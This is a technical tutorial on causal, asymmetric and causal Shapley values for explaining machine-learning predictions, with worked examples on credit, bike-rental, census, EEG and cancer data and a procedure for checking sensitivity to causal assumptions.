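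### Checking one feature at a time

Computing Shapley values requires the effect of setting every coalition of features, not just each single feature. With 20 features, there are more than a million coalitions. If there are no hidden common causes, all these effects are identifiable. If there are, some may not be, so Parafita and colleagues tested each new coalition as the calculation reached it and stopped if its effect was not identifiable, which could waste hours of computation.

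Witter and colleagues proved in February 2026 that it is enough to test the features one at a time. If the effect of setting each single feature on the outcome is identifiable, then so is the effect of setting any coalition. For 20 features, this takes 20 runs of a standard test called the ID algorithm, which needs only the graph and can run before any model fitting. The result holds under several conditions:

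- The graph is correct and marks every pair of variables that share a hidden cause.
- It has no cycles, so it cannot contain mutual influence.
- There is a single outcome.
- Every combination of values has a positive probability. Strongly dependent features can break this condition, for example if the data contain no 20-year-olds with a doctorate.
- The test makes no assumptions about the shape of the equations. An effect that fails might still be identifiable if, say, all effects are linear.

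In the credit example, let the outcome be default. Suppose each feature can affect all later ones, occupation affects hours but not the reverse, and family background is a hidden cause of both education and occupation. Age, sex, occupation and hours pass, but education fails because nobody can tell how much of its link with occupation is due to family background. This failure affects all five do-Shapley values, because the value of the coalition with education alone enters every feature's Shapley formula.

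Testing only the members of the coalitions of interest is not safe, because when a coalition fails, the single feature responsible may lie outside it, among features that affect the outcome only through the coalition's members. If any feature fails, Witter and colleagues suggest making stronger assumptions about the equations or finding an instrumental variable, a variable that shifts the feature and affects the outcome only through it.

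### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, which begins with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of other variables, then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independence allows only one direction. The algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that effects do not cancel exactly, but neither assumption holds in the tutoring example.

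The pattern often does not determine the direction of every arrow. If education affects occupation and occupation affects hours, then education and hours are independent once occupation is known. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if occupation affects both of the others. The algorithm cannot distinguish these three graphs, although anyone who knows that education usually comes first can rule out two of them.

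DirectLiNGAM can find the direction of every arrow, but only if all effects are linear, the noise is not Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes or cycles. For example, suppose X and the noise N are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, but −1 or 1 when Y is 0, so the error depends on Y. Only the correct direction, from X to Y, leaves an error that is independent of the predictor. If the variables are Gaussian, both directions do, so the method cannot tell which is correct.

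The algorithm looks for the variable whose prediction errors behave this way for each of the other variables, puts it first, removes its effect and repeats. It might suit continuous measurements from a machine with roughly linear behaviour. The credit data are a poor match, because sex and occupation are categories.

There is little evidence that causal graphs learned from data are reliable enough for Shapley values. Witter and colleagues used an algorithm called GRaSP to learn graphs for 156 datasets, because the real graphs were unknown. GRaSP leaves some edges undirected, so they used a simple greedy procedure to choose those directions. They then treated the learned graphs as the truth, which is reasonable for testing how fast and accurate a calculation is but does not test whether the graphs were right.

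At least one of the graphs looks wrong. In the graph for a dataset of Brazilian homes, the outcome is the home's area, and the eight variables that affect it include rent, property tax and fire insurance. But a larger home surely leads to higher rent and tax, not the other way round. Do-Shapley values from that graph would attribute part of a home's area to its property tax. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

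Errors of this kind may be more harmful in *Causal SHAP* because it uses the discovered graph twice. It samples each unknown feature based on the values of its causes in the graph, and it adjusts each feature's credit by the total strength of that feature's paths to the outcome. If the discovery algorithm misses a feature's only path to the outcome, that total is zero.

Parafita and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to errors in the graph. They suggest treating a graph learned from data as a first draft and refining it with expert knowledge or randomized experiments. A learned arrow that contradicts the known time order should be removed, even if it fits the data well.

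### Rerunning the analysis under rival graphs

Since some causal assumptions will remain doubtful, the analyst should find out how much they matter. Witter and colleagues leave this question to future work, but a simple procedure covers most cases:

1. Write down the preferred order or graph, and mark each assumption as certain or doubtful.
2. Make a rival version for each doubtful assumption by changing that assumption alone. One can switch a group's label, merge or split groups, reverse an arrow or add a hidden cause. If there is a discovered graph, include it as another rival.
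3. For do-Shapley values, run the single-feature checks on every version. If one fails, report that the values cannot be calculated under it. Leaving it out would make the results look more certain than they are.
4. Recalculate the values with the same model, cases, list of features, estimation method and random seed, so that any differences come from the causal assumptions.
5. Report each feature's lowest and highest value, whether its sign or rank changes, and which assumption is responsible.

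This example has three credit features: education, occupation (scored by skill level) and hours, each with mean 0 and variance 1. All the relationships are linear, with correlations of 0.5 between education and occupation, 0.4 between occupation and hours, and 0.2 between education and hours. The model is f = 6·occupation + 4·hours, and the applicant has the value 1 on each feature, so there are 10 units to divide among the features.

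| Assumption | Education | Occupation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education first, then occupation and hours with a hidden common cause | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Education first, then occupation and hours with mutual influence | 1.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Education, then occupation, then hours | 1.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| All three in one group with a hidden common cause | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Range | 0 to 1.9 | 4.4 to 6.0 | 3.1 to 4.0 |

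Occupation ranks first and education last under every assumption, so the analyst can report the ranking with some confidence. The label for occupation and hours hardly matters. Education's credit depends almost entirely on whether education affects the other two features, so any further research should address that question. Setting education to 1 raises the expected prediction by 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8 if it does affect them, but leaves it unchanged if a hidden cause explains the whole correlation.

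To show a complete explanation, the analyst should use one row of the table and name its assumptions. The ends of the ranges do not together form an explanation. The three highest values, for example, add up to 11.9 instead of 10 because they come from different versions.

The shapr package makes these reruns fairly easy, because the order, the labels and the choice between equal and asymmetric weights are separate settings. Causal values work only with its Monte Carlo estimators, and slow estimators such as conditional trees become even slower because the package may fit the same conditional distribution several times. *shapr* recommends the Gaussian, copula or autoencoder methods when running time matters. With asymmetric values, it is worth including rival causal structures that differ only in a very weak link, because adding even a link of zero strength can make these values jump.

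## Asymmetric Shapley values: restricting the order in which features enter

Asymmetric Shapley values exclude some of the orders in which the features could enter, or weight some orders more than others. The usual causal version includes only orders in which every cause enters before its known effects. The value function is still conditional.

### Weights on orders

Frye and colleagues give each order π a weight w(π). No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. The asymmetric Shapley value of feature i is

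φ_i = the sum, over all orders π, of w(π) × [ v(i and everyone before i in π) − v(everyone before i in π) ]

With w(π) = 1/n! for every order, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

Efficiency, linearity and nullity still hold under unequal weights because they hold within each single order, and a weighted average preserves them. In any one order, a feature's contribution is the change in v when it enters, so the contributions add up to v(all features) − v(no features). This change is linear in v, and it is zero for a feature that never changes v. Symmetry can fail because it compares two features. If both carry the same information, whichever enters first gets the credit, so their average contributions are equal only if the weights are symmetric between them.

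Frye and colleagues add that no other values satisfy these three axioms. This is true only with one more condition, that no feature gets a negative value if adding a feature never lowers v. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its version of the theorem. Without it, the weights on the orders could be negative. In the bike-rental example, the two orders give the season and the temperature (8, 2) and (0, 10), so weights of 2 and −1 would produce (16, −6). These values satisfy all three axioms, but temperature gets −6 even though learning it never lowers the expected output.

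The case for dropping symmetry is clearest with two features that are always equal. For the model f = x1 and the input (1, 1), ordinary conditional Shapley values split the 0.5 to be divided into 0.25 for each feature. If x1 causes x2, Frye and colleagues think one might prefer to give x1 all the credit, and letting causes enter first does this. But if x2 causes x1, the same rule gives x2 the whole 0.5 and gives nothing to x1, the only feature the model uses, so asymmetric values are a poor tool for debugging a model's code.

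### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to use causal knowledge. The distal approach requires causes to enter before their effects, and the proximate approach does the reverse. With no causal knowledge, both reduce to ordinary conditional Shapley values. In the bike-rental example, where the model is f = 10·x2, the season affects the temperature, so each approach leaves a single order.

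| Order | Warm day in summer (season, temperature) | Equally warm day in winter |
|---|---|---|
| Season first (distal) | (8, 2) | (−8, 18) |
| Temperature first (proximate) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Average of both | (4, 6) | (−4, 14) |

When the season enters first, its value is the change in the expected prediction from learning the season alone. Temperature then gets credit only for being higher or lower than normal for the season, so the same temperature gets 2 units of credit in summer and 18 in winter. When temperature enters first, it accounts for the whole prediction and the season adds nothing. Frye and colleagues use a variant of the proximate approach to test admissions models for discrimination.

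Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive the general formula for a linear model f = β1·x1 + β2·x2. Both features have mean 0, and one unit of x1 raises x2 by γ on average. With x1 first, the values are

- x1: (β1 + β2γ)·x1
- x2: β2·(x2 − γ·x1)

The coefficient of x1 is the sum of x1's direct effect, β1, and its indirect effect through x2, β2γ. In this simple case, it equals the total effect in a standard mediation analysis.

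Restricting the order does not guarantee that the attributions have a causal meaning, because v still uses the expectation after seeing a feature, not after setting it. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with obesity and sleep apnea. If the analyst does not know which comes first, the method averages over both orders, and obesity gets 4 of the 10 units even when the model uses only apnea. That is reasonable if the two conditions influence each other, but wrong as a causal explanation if a genetic predisposition causes both.

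Entering causes first also creates a problem when the outcome causes the features, as in much of medical diagnosis. Suppose a disease causes inflammation, which in turn causes fever, and a model predicts the disease from both. If the disease affects fever only through inflammation, fever adds nothing to an accurate model's prediction once inflammation is known. Inflammation enters first because it causes fever, so fever gets zero credit. In a risk model where diet affects weight and weight affects the disease, the same rule gives diet credit for all of its effect through weight. The rule therefore favours the feature farthest from the outcome in the risk model, but the feature nearest to it in the diagnostic model.

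### Finding the valid orders

With two groups of features, such as causes and effects, the analyst can easily draw a random valid order by shuffling each group separately and putting the causes first. The analyst then adds the features in that order, records how much each one changes v, and averages each feature's changes over many draws.

For more complicated graphs, picking at random at each step among the features whose causes have already entered can make some valid orders more likely than others. Suppose there are three features, where G causes D, and C has no known relation to either. The valid orders are GDC, GCD and CGD, and each should have probability 1/3. But this procedure picks C first half the time, so CGD gets probability 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/4.

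Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, correct this by weighting each candidate by the number of valid orders that begin with it. Two orders begin with G and one with C, so G is picked first with probability 2/3. Counting valid orders is hard for large graphs in general, but they give an exact method for graphs in which at most one path joins any two features, ignoring arrow direction. For other graphs, one can start from any valid order and repeatedly pick two adjacent features in it at random, swapping them if neither has to precede the other. After enough steps, all valid orders are about equally likely.

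When the valid orders are weighted equally, a constraint on two features can also change how they share credit with a third. In the example, G enters before C in two of the three orders, although the analyst knows nothing about how G and C are related. D enters before C in only one. An analyst who wants G and C to be equally likely to enter first has to choose different weights.

Exact calculation is sometimes possible because a feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, not on their order. With G, D and 12 other features, there are about 43.6 billion valid orders but only 12,288 valid coalitions. Van de Wiel and colleagues derive each coalition's weight for a feature from the number of valid orders in which exactly that coalition comes before the feature. In the three-feature example, D enters after G alone in one order and after both G and C in two, so the weights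 for D are 1/3 and 2/3.

Companeetz and colleagues tested a similar idea on graphs from a public collection. One graph, a medical network called Child, has 741 billion valid orders after they simplified it, but these fall into about 2,000 groups per feature. Their program found all the groups in under a second. When they sampled 1,000 orders instead, the average relative error was about 8 percent, and the largest relative errors were in values close to zero. They knew the features' distribution exactly, but with real data there would also be errors in the conditional expectations.

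Restricting the order can make an intractable calculation manageable. Suppose one feature causes all the others, and the others are independent of each other once its value is known. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are then hard to calculate even for very simple models, because half of the coalitions leave out the common cause, and without it the remaining features are dependent. If the common cause always enters first, the remaining features can be treated as independent, and fast methods for independent features apply. Companeetz and colleagues prove that asymmetric values can be calculated efficiently in this setting for exactly those types of model whose ordinary values can be calculated efficiently when features are independent.

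### Census data: sex moves from a small value to the largest

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on 12 features from census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to enter before the other eight features, which include education, marital status and occupation. Only one in 495 possible orders meets this condition. They then averaged the values over the data, so each feature's value was its share of the model's accuracy.

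They compared three sets of values. Under the marginal rule, marital status had a larger value than relationship, a feature with categories such as "husband". Under the conditional rule with all orders, the two had equal values because they are strongly correlated. Sex had a relatively small value. With the four background features first, sex had the largest value, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. This is substantial, because the model's accuracy of about 85 percent was only about 9 points higher than the 76 percent from always guessing the lower income.

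The conditional and asymmetric values use the same v, so the change for sex comes entirely from restricting the orders. When all orders count, sex often enters after relationship or marital status, when it adds little information. When it enters early, it is also credited with the information it carries about marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours.

The 3 points measure how much sex helps predict income before the other eight features are available. They do not show whether the network uses the sex column directly or how much income would change if the features downstream of sex changed. Frye and colleagues estimated the conditional distribution with an untuned autoencoder and did not repeat the analysis with another estimator.

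The two group totals are easier to interpret than the individual values. The values of the four background features add up to the gain in accuracy from those four alone, and the values of the other eight add up to the accuracy the model would lose without them. This holds for any split into an earlier and a later group, so the method can help decide whether the later features are worth collecting.

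### Brain signals: almost all the credit goes to the first 25 steps

Frye and colleagues' other experiment with a natural order used recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Each recording lasts one second and has 178 time steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure is either under way throughout a recording or absent from it. A recurrent neural network distinguished the two cases with 98.3 percent accuracy.

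The time steps can enter in only one order, so there is nothing to average. The asymmetric Shapley value of step t is the accuracy from the first t steps minus the accuracy from the first t − 1. These values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole second.

According to the paper's appendix, Frye and colleagues calculated the ordinary values with the marginal rule and the asymmetric ones with the conditional rule, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the order. The order is probably the main reason, because each recording is an arbitrary second of continuous activity. No part of it should be systematically more informative than another, so ordinary conditional values should also be spread out. Frye and colleagues did not calculate those values for these data, although they did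 for the census.

When credit is concentrated in the first 25 steps, it means that those steps give the network nearly all the information it needs, not that something important happens in the first seventh of a second. If the steps entered in reverse, the last 25 would presumably get the credit instead.

To test whether the asymmetric values can be interpreted as accuracy, Frye and colleagues trained separate networks on the first t steps, five for each t. The accuracy of these networks closely followed the running total of the values. As with their earlier retraining test on drug use, the two should agree whenever the original model is good. Someone deciding how long to record a signal can therefore use one model instead of training hundreds.

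### A causal link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when the analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Their example is the XOR function of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input whose output is 1, the expected output is 1/2 before either feature is known. It stays at 1/2 once one feature is known, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ. It rises to 1 once both are known.

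Whichever feature enters second therefore gets the whole 1/2. If both orders are allowed, the values are (1/4, 1/4). If the analyst then adds an arrow from x1 to x2 with a strength of zero, the model and the data stay the same, but only one order remains valid and the values become (0, 1/2). An arrow in the other direction would give (1/2, 0).

Asymmetric Shapley values can change abruptly when a very weak causal link is removed, and better data would not solve this. Heskes and colleagues consider a link of strength ε between two features in the case (0, 0), where the output is 0. With an arrow from x1 to x2, the asymmetric values are 0 and −(1 − ε)/2. They approach (0, −1/2) as ε shrinks, but without the arrow they are (−1/4, −1/4). Neural networks trained on samples of 100 cases showed the same jump. Causal Shapley values that weight all feature orders equally approach (−1/4, −1/4) gradually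 as the link weakens.

Moving x1 from first to second place changes its value by

I = v(x1 and x2) − v(x1 only) − v(x2 only) + v(none)

and changes the value of x2 by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the bike-rental example, I is 10 − 8 − 10 + 0 = −8. It is negative because the season and the temperature overlap in what they reveal, and the order decides who gets the credit for the overlap. It makes sense to consult causal knowledge about that, since the overlap exists because the season affects the temperature. For XOR, I is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2. It is positive because neither feature is any use without the other. Knowing whether x1 causes x2 gives no reason to credit their joint effect to one of them.

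The example also contradicts a remark by Frye and colleagues about the census results. They write that letting features enter first either raises their values or leaves them unchanged. This is plausible when features mostly overlap, but x1 in the XOR example falls from 1/4 to 0 when it enters first.

Defenders of asymmetric values can reply that some orders are facts about the data rather than guesses about causes. Suppose the reading x1 arrives on Monday and x2 on Tuesday. The forecast is still 1/2 after Monday's reading and becomes 1 on Tuesday. The values (0, 1/2) correctly record how the forecast changed, whether or not Monday's reading affected Tuesday's. Heskes and colleagues partly accept this, saying that unequal weights may be preferable when there is a clear order in time. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to credit the root cause in a chain of events.

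The objection is therefore strongest when the order rests on a weak or doubtful causal link, and rerunning the analysis without that link is most useful in those cases.

### When the order matters under the marginal rule

One could also combine a causal order with marginal values, but for many models this would change nothing. If the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, as a linear model is, each feature contributes the same amount in every order, so the weights given to the orders don't affect its value.

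Van de Wiel and colleagues say in general terms that ordinary and asymmetric marginal values are identical, but their formulas are for linear models. The XOR example already shows that the statement is not true of all models, since the marginal and conditional rules agree when features are independent. It also fails for dependent features if the model contains an interaction. Suppose that warm weather attracts more cyclists in summer than in winter, and the bike-rental model is

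f = 10·x2 + 5·x1·x2

As before, both features have mean 0, and the expected value of x2 is 0.8 when x1 is 1. If x1 also has variance 1, the average of x1·x2 is 0.8 and the average prediction is 5 × 0.8 = 4. On a warm summer day (x1 = 1, x2 = 1), the prediction is 15, which is 11 above the average and leaves 11 units to divide between the features. The marginal rule gives v = 0 for the season alone and v = 10 for the temperature alone.

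| Order | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Season first | −4 | 15 |
| Temperature first | 5 | 6 |

The season's value changes sign, to −4, because the marginal rule, once it holds the season fixed, draws temperatures from the whole year. This breaks the link between season and temperature that had raised the average prediction to 4, so the −4 has little to do with summer. Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that an analyst who accounts for the direction of a dependence should also account for the dependence itself. This is a good reason to use the conditional rule with asymmetric values.

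### Genes and tumour stage

Van de Wiel and colleagues applied asymmetric values to a common problem in medicine. Adding genetic data to a model that already includes disease stage often improves the predictions very little. This may be because genes influence how far the disease has progressed, so the stage already carries some of their information. Researchers who overlook this may conclude that genes hardly matter.

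The data covered 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that the study counted. A random forest used the activity of 500 genes, two summaries of the genetic data, tumour stage, age, gender and the side of the tumour to predict how long patients would remain free of relapse. Its C-index on test patients was 0.754. The C-index is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by how soon they relapse, so guessing scores 0.5. A forest without genetic data reached 0.731, which suggests that the genetic data adds only 0.023 to the C-index.

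Shapley values divide the full 0.254 improvement over guessing among the features. For the asymmetric version, van de Wiel and colleagues required the genetic features to enter before tumour stage and put no constraint on the other three features.

| Features | Ordinary conditional values | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
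| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour side | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Ordinary conditional Shapley values account for most of the increase in the genes' share. They raise it from 0.023 to 0.130 because they also include coalitions in which stage is unknown. Restricting the order adds another 0.043.

Only 0.029 of that comes from tumour stage. The remaining 0.014 comes from age, gender and tumour side, although the analysis assumed no order between them and the genes. This may partly be a side effect of weighting all valid orders equally. With three genetic features that must all precede stage, each enters before age in 60 percent of the valid orders instead of 50.

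The assumed order may also be wrong. Inherited variants and early mutations precede the stage of a tumour, but the forest used gene activity, which can change as a tumour grows. If stage also affects gene activity, some of the credit that moved to the genes belongs to stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions. They preferred asymmetric to causal values because asymmetric values do not require knowing whether hidden common causes or mutual influence linked the genes to features such as age, which they could not determine.

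### Preferences instead of strict rules

An order constraint can require G to enter before C, but it can't make that order merely more likely. The priority-aware Shapley value of Lee, Liu and colleagues keeps the strict constraints and also gives each feature a positive weight λ. A larger λ makes the feature more likely to enter late. They developed the method mainly to value training data, where a copied example should enter after the original and a less trusted source can enter late, but the same formula works for features.

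The method builds each order from the end. At each step, it considers the features that could come last among those that remain, and favours them in proportion to λ. A correction factor ensures that equal weights make all valid orders equally likely. With S_t for the first t features of the order and M_t for the features that could come last in S_t, the probability of an order is proportional to the product, over all positions t, of

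λ(feature at t) × (number of features in M_t) / (sum of λ over M_t)

In the example where G must precede D, equal weights give each of the three orders probability 1/3. If C has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the probabilities are 0.6 for GDC, 0.3 for GCD and 0.1 for CGD. C then usually enters last, but G still precedes D in every order.

Lee, Liu and colleagues suggest varying one feature's weight while holding the rest fixed, to see how much its value depends on when it enters. They tried this on the census data with 12 features, using weights from 1/256 to 256. Age, sex and race lost value as they entered later, while native country, relationship and occupation gained value. Marital status hardly changed. For some features, the value did not move steadily in one direction.

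Extending the XOR example shows how this can happen. Let x3 be an exact copy of x1, and suppose the output is 1. If x1 enters first, it adds nothing because it is uninformative without x2. If it enters last, it adds nothing because x3 has already supplied the same information. It contributes 1/2 only when it enters after x2 and before x3, so its value is 0 at both extremes of λ and 1/12 when all orderings have equal weight. Comparing only the earliest and latest positions would suggest that the order makes no difference to x1's value.

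The values also changed noticeably with the choice of graph. Lee, Liu and colleagues used both Frye and colleagues' two groups and a more detailed graph with further relations suggested by an AI, such as education before occupation. They then deleted or added one arrow at a time in the detailed graph. Most of these edits changed the values as a whole by less than 5 percent, but a few had a much larger effect.

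This suggests that not every doubtful arrow causes a jump like the one in the XOR example, though the evidence comes from one model and one dataset. A small overall change can also hide a large relative change in a feature whose Shapley value is small. The ranking of arrows by their effect is more useful to an analyst, because it shows which causal assumptions to check with an expert first.

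## Causal Shapley values: intervening on real-world features

Asymmetric values use causal knowledge to decide when a feature enters, but they still calculate v(S) from what one would expect after seeing the known features. Causal Shapley values give every order equal weight and change v(S) instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)]

The value of a coalition S is the model's average prediction after setting the real-world features in S to their values in the case at hand and letting the effects spread to the other features. The Shapley formula stays the same, so all four axioms still hold. Under nullity, a feature now gets zero if setting it never changes the expected prediction, either directly as a model input or through its effects on other features.

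### Changing a form and changing the world

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression, but they define an intervention as changing an input to the model. Heskes and colleagues define it as changing the real-world thing that the inputs describe, such as a day or a person. In a bike-rental model, changing the season input to "summer" doesn't change the temperature input, but if it really were summer, the day would probably be warmer.

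The two readings agree when no feature affects another. In *FADO*, which presents a method for estimating the effects of interventions from a table of data, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) note that "interventional" SHAP matches Pearl's do-calculus only if the causal graph is flat, meaning that no feature has a cause in the graph. The two readings still agree when features share a hidden cause, because setting one of those features doesn't change the others. But in a lender's data, age affects education and education affects occupation, so the two readings give different values.

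### Direct and indirect effects

When feature i enters after the features in S, the expected prediction can change for two reasons. The model receives a new value for i, and the features that are still unknown may have a new distribution. Heskes and colleagues measure the two changes one after the other, with X_rest now standing for the features outside both S and i:

- Direct effect: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) given do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_rest) given do(x_S)]
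- Indirect effect: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) given do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) given do(x_S)]

One term appears in both lines with opposite signs, so the two effects add up to the full change in v. Averaging each effect over all orders splits the feature's Shapley value into a direct part and an indirect part.

In the running example, the model is f = 10·x2, the season x1 affects the temperature x2, and both equal 1. If the season enters first, setting its input to 1 while drawing temperatures from the whole year leaves the expected prediction at 0, so its direct effect is 0. Drawing temperatures from that season instead raises the expected prediction to 8, so its indirect effect is 8. The temperature then adds a direct effect of 2. In the other order, the temperature adds 10 and the season adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the season gets 4, all indirect, and the temperature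 gets 6, all direct.

The temperature's direct effect of 6 is smaller than its marginal value of 10, even though marginal values contain only direct effects. In half of the orders, the season has already raised the expected temperature to 0.8, so learning the actual temperature adds less.

The differences between the variants are clearer if the model uses both features. Let f = 5·x1 + 10·x2, and let both features have variance 1. There are then 15 units to divide between the two features on the warm summer day.

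| Values | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Temperature, direct | Temperature, indirect | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | (5, 10) |
| Conditional | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | (7, 8) |
| Causal | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | (9, 6) |
| Asymmetric, season first | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | (13, 2) |

Conditional values can be split in the same way by conditioning on a feature's observed value instead of setting it by intervention. The temperature then has an "indirect effect" of 2 through the season, because a warm day is evidence of summer. Causal values exclude this effect because warming a day does not turn it into summer.

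The split between direct and indirect effects is less clear when the features interact. In the model f = 10·x2 + 5·x1·x2 from the previous section, the average prediction is 4. Setting the season input to "summer" while still drawing temperatures from the whole year lowers the expected prediction to 0, so the direct effect is −4. Letting the temperature follow the season then adds an indirect effect of 12. If the temperature changes first and the season input second, both effects are 4. The total is 8 either way, but its division depends on which order we choose by convention, so an analyst should not read much into a negative direct effect from such a model.

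### Four causal graphs that fit the same data

With f = 10·x2, the Shapley values depend on v(x1 only), the expected prediction after setting x1 to 1. The four causal structures described earlier fit the same data but give two different values for v(x1 only). If x1 causes x2, or the two influence each other, setting x1 shifts the expected value of x2 as much as observing x1 does, so v(x1 only) = 8. If x2 causes x1, or a hidden cause affects both, setting x1 does not affect x2, so v(x1 only) = 0.

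The other three coalitions have the same values in every graph because the model does not use x1. The table gives the resulting Shapley values of (x1, x2).

| Structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (8, 2) | (4, 6) | (8, 2) |
| x2 causes x1 | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
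| Hidden common cause | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Mutual influence | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |

Marginal and conditional values are the same for all four graphs. Asymmetric conditional values change with the direction of an arrow, but they cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. As the previous section explained, both feature orders count in both cases, so obesity gets credit even if a genetic predisposition causes both it and sleep apnea.

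Choosing an order would not solve this. The answer for a hidden common cause matches the one for "apnea first" only because the model does not use obesity. With f = 5·x1 + 10·x2, which uses both features, the causal answer under a hidden common cause is (5, 10), whereas the conditional rule gives (13, 2) for one order and (1, 14) for the other.

Causal values with equal weights match conditional values in the first and last rows of the table. They match in the first row only because the model ignores the season. When f also used the season, the conditional values were (7, 8) and the causal values were (9, 6).

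### From a causal order to a formula

Calculating v(S) requires the distribution of the unknown features after an intervention on the features in S. If the analyst knows the complete causal order and there are no hidden common causes, this distribution is the product of each unknown feature's distribution given its direct causes. During sampling, causes in S take the values set by the intervention, and other causes take the values already drawn.

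Analysts rarely know the complete order, so Heskes and colleagues use the ordered groups and labels described earlier, which together form a chain graph. The distribution P(X_rest given do(X_S = x_S)) is then a product with one factor per group:

- hidden common cause: P(unknown features in the group, given all features in earlier groups)
- mutual influence: P(unknown features in the group, given all features in earlier groups and the known features in this group)

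The proof applies the rules of do-calculus to one group at a time. Setting a feature in a later group cannot affect the current group, so one can ignore it. Setting a feature in an earlier group has the same effect as observing it, so an ordinary conditional distribution is enough. For known features in the same group, the label determines whether to ignore them or condition on them.

The right-hand side of the formula contains no interventions, so the methods that estimate conditional distributions for conditional Shapley values can estimate every factor, provided that the order and the labels are correct.

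### Drawing the unknown features group by group

The sampling algorithm follows the formula:

1. Start with the first group in the causal order. Keep its known features at their actual values.
2. Draw its unknown features given the values this row already has for earlier groups. If the label is mutual influence, also condition on the group's known features.
3. Do the same for each later group until the row is complete, then run the model on it.
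4. Repeat many times and average the predictions.

In the earlier credit model, f = 6·occupation + 4·hours, education comes first in the causal ordering and the other two features form one group. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the applicant's value for each is 1. To estimate v(hours only), the algorithm first draws education from its overall distribution, because hours come later and cannot affect it, and then draws occupation.

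If hours and occupation share a hidden common cause, occupation depends only on the drawn education and averages 0, so v(hours only) = 4. If they influence each other, occupation has a mean of about 0.44 × education + 0.31 × hours, which averages 0.31 because education averages 0, and v(hours only) is about 5.9. The conditional rule would give 6.4, because long hours are also evidence of more education, which in turn goes with more skilled occupations. The causal calculation leaves out that backward inference from hours to education.

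Implementing the published pseudocode as written can give wrong results when a group of features has a hidden common cause. The pseudocode draws the unknown features independently of each other, but the formula uses their joint distribution. Intervening on one feature cuts that feature's link to the hidden cause, but the features that haven't been set remain dependent on each other. For example, suppose f = x1·x2, the average of x1·x2 is 0.8, and at least one of the two features has mean 0. Independent draws would then give an average prediction of 0 instead of 0.8. The error makes no difference if the model is linear and the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, but it can matter otherwise.

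When all the features are in one group, there are no earlier groups to condition on. The formula then reduces to P(X_rest) if the features share a hidden common cause, which gives marginal Shapley values, and to P(X_rest given X_S = x_S) if they influence each other, which gives conditional ones.

Asymmetric causal Shapley values equal asymmetric conditional ones if causes must enter before effects and every group is labelled as mutual influence. In any valid order, each group is complete before a later one begins, so no known feature comes after an unknown one in the causal order. Observing the known features' values therefore gives the same expectations as setting them.

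### The bike-rental study

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on 2011 and 2012 data for daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, for 100 rounds on a random 80 percent of the days. The model used seven features: the number of days since January 2011 (the trend), two cyclical variables for the season, temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity.

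The causal order was trend, then season, then weather. The two season variables were assumed to share a hidden common cause, and the weather variables to influence each other. The distributions were estimated with a multivariate Gaussian. Marginal Shapley values attributed the predictions mainly to temperature, while causal Shapley values gave the season much more credit for the high predictions in summer and the low ones in winter.

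They then compared two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature. On October 10 it was 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On December 3 it was 13.27 degrees, and the model predicted 6,241. The temperature was rather low for October but high for December.

- Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, with temperature as the main factor and hardly any credit for the season.
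- Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, which comes earlier in the causal order.
- Causal values gave credit to both the season and the temperature, and explained the two days differently.

The running example shows the same pattern more simply. A summer day and an equally warm winter day both have marginal values of (0, 10), but the causal values are (4, 6) for the summer day and (−4, 14) for the winter day.

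However, the conditional values in that example change in exactly the same way, so the bike study needed a comparison with ordinary conditional values to show what the causal assumptions add. Heskes and colleagues did not report one. *shapr* repeats the analysis and includes ordinary conditional values, but leaves out causal values with equal weights. Its conditional values for the main season variable stayed close to zero, which suggests that the two variants differ on these data, although the results come from separate analyses.

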